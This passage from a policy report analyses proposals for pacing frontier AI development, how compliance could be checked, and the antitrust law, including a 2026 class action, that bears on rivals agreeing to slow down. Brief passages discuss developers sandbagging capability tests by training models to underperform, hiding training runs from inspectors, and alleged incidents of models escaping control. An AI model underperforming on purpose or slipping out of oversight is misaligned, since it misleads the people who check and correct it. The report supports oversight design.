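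The other missing party is the US government. Alberto reports that Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". Trump also described the Accord as "self-policing". Amodei thinks some kinds of coordination are legally difficult without government support, and the companies' September statements have already led to a lawsuit. Altman answered that OpenAI need not wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before it addresses safety. That argument applies more easily to evaluators and safeguards than to a shared limit on how fast companies develop AI.

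The administration doesn't oppose every delay, though. In the summer of 2026 it held back models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, with few rules and little transparency, as Nolan notes. Officials willing to hold back individual models might later accept a general rule, especially after another serious incident, but there was no sign of this by early December.

### A limit on ability

Altman and Brockman published their proposal on the same day as Amodei's second essay. They want developers to agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people. These limits would apply to what a model can do, regardless of how quickly its developer got there.

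Such a limit directly targets the danger they fear, that people will lose control of systems much more capable than themselves. It is also very hard to measure. A model may be far better at mathematics than any mathematician and still fail at tasks that an office worker finds easy, so "twice as capable as a person" has no obvious meaning. Developers could set separate limits for hacking, biology and AI research, but they would need tests that still work well above human level, where people struggle to write the questions or judge the answers.

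A cap would also give developers a reason to score low on tests, whereas now high scores win them customers. A low score would give a developer more time before it reached the cap, and it could get one by prompting its model badly or training it to underperform.

OpenAI has published figures on its models' perplexity over time, which Mowshowitz calls an excellent sign. Perplexity is a useful measure of progress in pre-training, but later reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking with little change in how well it predicts ordinary text. A limit based on perplexity would therefore miss some of the most dangerous improvements. Amodei's waiting period avoids most of these difficulties, but a company could obey it and still build a dangerously capable model a few months later.

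| Arrangement | Trigger | Limit | Checker | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Frontier Model Forum** | A member finds a flaw, threat or dangerous ability | None | None known | None known |
| **White House Accord** | Training or using a capable model | None on speed | An auditor the company chooses, and a board committee | None |
| **Embedded evaluators** | Continuous or agreed for a fixed period | None on speed | The evaluators | Bad publicity |
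| **Coordinated pausing** | A model fails a safety test | Related work stops at every developer | The public, the developers, a shared auditor or a regulator | From bad publicity to legal sanctions |
| **Amodei's speed limit** | A developer trains a new frontier model | 60 to 90 days before the model helps to build the next | A government agency and embedded evaluators | Depends on the law |
| **Altman and Brockman** | AI nears an agreed margin above people | No development beyond that margin | Developers would have to agree on one | No role for governments in imposing one |

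### What a checker would have to see

To check whether a company is keeping to a limit on its pace of development, an inspector needs to know when its training runs start, what its computers are doing, and which models its staff use. Outsiders can see very little of this. They can estimate a data centre's size from its buildings and electricity supply, but not how its chips are used, because the same chips can serve customers one day and train a new model the next.

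Inside the company, an inspector could audit computing power as a bank audits money, by comparing the total with the recorded uses. A developer with 500,000 chips that promised not to start a frontier training run for 90 days would have 1.08 billion chip-hours to account for. If its records covered 95 per cent of them, 54 million would be missing. On Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, that is enough for almost four training runs the size of GPT-4's, based on the research group Epoch AI's estimate for that model, but well below the largest runs since then. Careful accounting could therefore expose a secret frontier run, but a 5 per cent gap would leave plenty of room for experiments that make the next run more efficient.

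A team can also hide capabilities work by describing it as safety research. To enforce a waiting period, an inspector would need records of who used the new model and for what, and would have to talk to some of those people in private. METR might be able to do this at Anthropic. Apollo would find it harder at OpenAI, because it must involve the company before having a serious conversation with anyone not on the approved list.

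Companies may not know about their own violations. According to ITPro, California's attorney general alleges in a lawsuit against OpenAI that the company lost control of its models in 80 incidents, including the Hugging Face breach. If he is right, an inspector who relied on public disclosures would have missed nearly all of them.

Cheating also has to be detected quickly. In formal models, a firm that can hide its progress for long enough gains by breaking its promise. Nobody can make a company forget what it learned from a forbidden training run. Its rivals can only speed up in response, which ends the agreement, and a fine would have to exceed the value of the lead. Rivals are so close together that a company that cheated the day after a quarterly inspection could pass its nearest competitor before the next one.

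Evaluators now publish too slowly to show rivals that an agreement is being kept. Apollo's work at OpenAI is due to last four months, and OpenAI can ask for redactions before the results come out. But most of what a rival needs to know is simple, such as whether a training run has begun or whether a company has respected its waiting period. An evaluator could report this within days without revealing how the model works.

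METR is in the best position to try checking an agreement between Anthropic and OpenAI, because it works inside both companies. Its role is close to that of the shared auditor Alaga and Schuett proposed, but its access to OpenAI mainly covers one training run and the monitoring system. Both companies would have to give METR more access and let it tell each of them whether the other was keeping the agreement.

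## Whether antitrust law lets rivals agree to slow down

If METR told Anthropic and OpenAI whether each was keeping an agreement to slow down, a court might treat its reports as proof that the two competitors had made an illegal deal. In the United States, the risk comes mainly from Section 1 of the Sherman Act, an 1890 antitrust law that prohibits every "contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade".

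### How Section 1 works

Under Section 1, a plaintiff has to show that separate companies made an agreement. The law therefore doesn't apply to a company that slows down by itself, and it generally doesn't apply if a rival sees the slowdown and independently decides to do the same. But an agreement doesn't have to be in writing, and courts can infer one from the information companies share and how they behave.

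It is hard to predict what a court will infer, as two cases about hotel prices show. In July 2026, a federal appeals court revived a lawsuit claiming that casino-hotels in Atlantic City had fixed room rates through shared software, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). The hotels had allegedly given the software current, unpublished data on prices and occupancy and largely followed its recommendations. Eleven months earlier, the appeals court that covers California had upheld the dismissal of a similar case about Las Vegas. An evaluator that passed each developer's training plans to the others could play much the same role as the software.

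If there is an agreement, the court has to decide how closely to examine it. Courts condemn some agreements, such as those to fix prices or limit output, without considering the reasons for them, because they nearly always harm competition. Lawyers call these agreements illegal per se. Felstead explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) that a joint pause might fall into this category, because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

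That outcome isn't certain. Felstead cites *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), which concerned a cap on televised college football games. The Supreme Court wrote that it ordinarily condemns limits on output without weighing their effects, but it weighed the effects of this cap because sports teams can't play each other without agreeing on some rules. The colleges' association still lost. AI developers would find it hard to use its argument, since each of them can sell a model without agreeing on anything with its rivals.

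Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing their harms to competition against their benefits to it. Safety doesn't easily count as one of those benefits. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to worse engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had chosen competition, so an industry that considers competition too dangerous has to ask Congress to change the law.

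Safety can still help a defence when it makes a product better for the people who buy it. If two developers design a test together and their customers get more reliable agents, the developers can present this as a competitive benefit. A pause meant mainly to protect people who never bought a model is much harder to describe that way. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on outsiders, but he doesn't expect a company's lawyers to rely on that.

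### Four agreements

A legal analysis published by Mondaq sorts types of safety cooperation by how close they come to the decisions companies normally compete on. Together with Felstead's article, it gives a rough ranking of the types of cooperation.

| What rivals agree to do | Legal risk | Whose analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Report a newly discovered flaw, such as a jailbreak | Probably safe | Mondaq |
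| Use a common safety test | Probably safe if each company decides alone how to respond to the result | Mondaq on joint testing, Felstead on responses |
| Delay a release | Exposed, and possibly illegal per se | Felstead |
| Limit training | Exposed, and possibly illegal per se | Felstead; Mondaq also places it near the line |

Reporting a flaw to a rival carries the least antitrust risk when the report contains only technical information. For example, Anthropic could tell OpenAI how a jailbreak works and how to block it. The risk would be greater if Anthropic added that it was postponing its next model until March because of the jailbreak and asked what OpenAI planned to do, because the companies would then be discussing release dates.

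A shared test can harm competition if the companies that write it use it to exclude others. In the early 1980s, makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring recruited people to join a fire-safety association and vote against approving plastic pipe. They won the vote, and the Supreme Court later refused to shield them from antitrust liability. Large AI developers could similarly design a test that only a company with their computing power could run. They would face less antitrust risk if smaller developers could help write the test and use it at a reasonable price.

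The legal risk grows when a failed test obliges other companies to act. Felstead applies this point to Alaga and Schuett's scheme for coordinated pausing. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, the antitrust risk is low. If they sign a contract to pause together, a court could rule the contract illegal per se. Hiring the same auditor under separate contracts is easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still stop another company's work.

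The features that make a pause trustworthy also help prove that an agreement exists. A plaintiff could use a promise to stop, a duty to notify rivals, inspections and a penalty for cheating as evidence. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can pace themselves without a contract by watching each other and responding. Section 1 is less of an obstacle to this kind of restraint, but it works only if rivals can see each other's progress, and companies that arranged to reveal their progress to one another would again create evidence of an agreement.

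An agreement to limit training could be legally risky even if it didn't delay any product. If Anthropic and OpenAI signed a contract to wait 60 days before using any new frontier model for research, they could argue that customers lost nothing during that time, which might reduce the damages they owed. But they would still be liable if the court treated a limit on development as a limit on output.

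European law also restricts agreements to limit research. The EU's main ban on anticompetitive agreements expressly mentions limits on technical development. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. Daimler escaped a fine because it reported the cartel. AI developers could reply that their agreement would reduce harm, whereas the carmakers' agreement left the air dirtier. But they couldn't rely on the lack of a signed agreement to protect them. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) notes in a discussion of pricing algorithms that European enforcers can act against concerted practices or information exchanges without proving a formal agreement.

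### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei published his first essay on pacing, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. Levine (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* that the case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, rests on a single claim under Section 1. The plaintiffs want the court to end the alleged agreement and award them three times their losses, as antitrust law allows.

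The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the public replies from Altman, Musk and Hassabis as acceptances. They also cite the July letter signed by staff at several developers, and allege that a working group of company representatives has met regularly since then. In mid-September OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The complaint contains no internal documents or confidential witnesses, according to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*.

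Amodei had written that the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The plaintiffs use this as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. An innocent explanation is that Amodei asked for permission because he hadn't yet agreed on anything with his rivals.

The public replies are weak evidence of a deal to slow down. Altman's promise to admit embedded evaluators sets no limit on pace, and Musk and Hassabis endorsed the essay only in general terms. The companies then kept releasing models all autumn, which disappointed people who wanted a slowdown but would help the defence. The private meetings could matter more. If the case gets far enough for the plaintiffs to demand documents, they might find a specific promise in the records.

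The plaintiffs must also prove harm. They call their loss a quality-adjusted overcharge, meaning that they paid the same price for a product that improved more slowly than it would have under competition. Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month for a service that is worth only $18 because of an illegal slowdown. The loss is $2 a month, which the court would triple to $6. For 10 million subscribers over a year, damages would total $720 million.

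Any such loss will be difficult to prove. The plaintiffs concede that an agreement made in September could not yet have affected the models on sale, but they argue that it has already changed the companies' incentives to invest in and release models. A federal judge recently dismissed a comparable claim by consumers that Google's deals to be the default search engine had held back innovation. According to Legal 500, the judge found no evidence that better search options would have existed without those deals. Subscribers to Claude would similarly need evidence of how good Claude would have been without the agreement.

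The plaintiffs don't claim that the companies' fears are false. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies controlled its safety. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs accept each company's right to slow down alone and to ask the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. They object only to a joint decision, arguing in the complaint that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous" (quoted in CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*). The Supreme Court's objection to the engineers was very similar.

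SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and invoke arbitration. The plaintiffs opposed this on 27 October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). By 16 November the judge had refused to let SpaceXAI separate (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). That ruling did not decide whether the companies had broken the law. The case was then still a proposed class action, and in early October the court's calendar showed a first case conference on 23 December.

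### What officials have offered

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), is suspicious of the companies' motives. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," he said in September, meaning that established companies might use both to keep out competitors. Stanley Woodward, who then led the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more welcoming. He suggested that existing law leaves room for cooperation on safety, and said any frontier developer with a concern "would get a meeting". But in July President Trump had nominated Adam Candeub to lead the division, so developers can't be sure Woodward's view will last.

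Their predecessors see no need for an exemption either. Jonathan Kanter, who once ran the antitrust division, argues that the law doesn't prohibit legitimate safety collaboration. Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, points out that existing laws cover dangerous products.

A developer that accepted Woodward's offer could describe the planned collaboration in detail to the Justice Department and request a business review letter, which would state whether the department currently intends to challenge the plan. The FTC can issue similar advisory opinions. A letter suits a narrow project such as a shared test, but it doesn't bind subscribers or state attorneys general, who can still sue. It could also arrive too late if the two sides spent months settling the details.

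The Justice Department is also reportedly considering general guidance. Woodward alluded to a 2014 statement in which his department and the FTC explained that companies could share technical information about cyberattacks with little antitrust risk. The statement covered information such as the signatures of known attacks and ways to block them, but not prices, output or business plans. Similar guidance would reassure developers that share information about jailbreaks, but Mondaq notes that it wouldn't necessarily settle questions about pace or release dates.

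Felstead wants the agencies to deal with those questions too by explaining when they would judge a joint pause under the rule of reason. They have an opportunity to do so because they are revising their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, last issued in 2000, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). The AI guidance that the Justice Department announced on 3 December instead tells prosecutors how to assess companies' compliance programmes, according to STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026).

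Only Congress can grant a new exemption. In 2015 it passed a narrow one that let companies share information about cyber threats. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and regulators about a much broader exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Republican Senator Josh Hawley has said "there is no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption.

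For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, put the question to a panel of unnamed antitrust experts. Almost none wanted Congress to write an exemption, and the most common answer was that guidance would be enough. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another argued that *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) may prevent officials from weighing safety against lost competition, in which case even well-written guidance could not make a joint pause legally safe.

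Congress could also require developers to slow down. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution, because companies that obey a binding law aren't conspiring. The speed limit in Amodei's November essay would work this way, and antitrust law generally lets rivals lobby for it together.

### A barrier or an excuse

Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Miller writes in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that several existing routes leave developers more room for joint safety work than one would expect from the debate over an exemption.

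The sceptics are right that antitrust law doesn't explain most of the developers' failures to coordinate. It doesn't stop OpenAI from letting its assessors talk to more of its staff. It didn't require the White House Accord to leave the choice of auditor to each company, and it has never prevented Google from publishing a model card on time. Each company can also slow down alone, as Anthropic did in November.

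If developers are in a coordination game, though, slowing down alone is a poor substitute for an agreement. Each developer would need a promise from its rivals that it can verify, and antitrust law makes such a promise risky. Felstead writes that the fear of years of litigation deters companies even from collaborations that would survive in court. Defendants have to pay lawyers to answer even a weak case. The subscribers' lawsuit supports his claim, since an essay and a few friendly replies were enough to get four companies sued within a week.

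Anthropic's claim that antitrust law holds it back is more credible than the same claim from a company that does nothing, because Anthropic has postponed a training run and asked for legislation that would bind it too. It could strengthen that claim by asking the Justice Department about one small step, such as letting METR tell Anthropic and OpenAI whether the other has begun a frontier training run. If the department objected, the companies could fairly blame the law. If it approved and they still didn't go ahead, they could cite the risk of private lawsuits, but commercial reluctance would be a more likely explanation than it is now.
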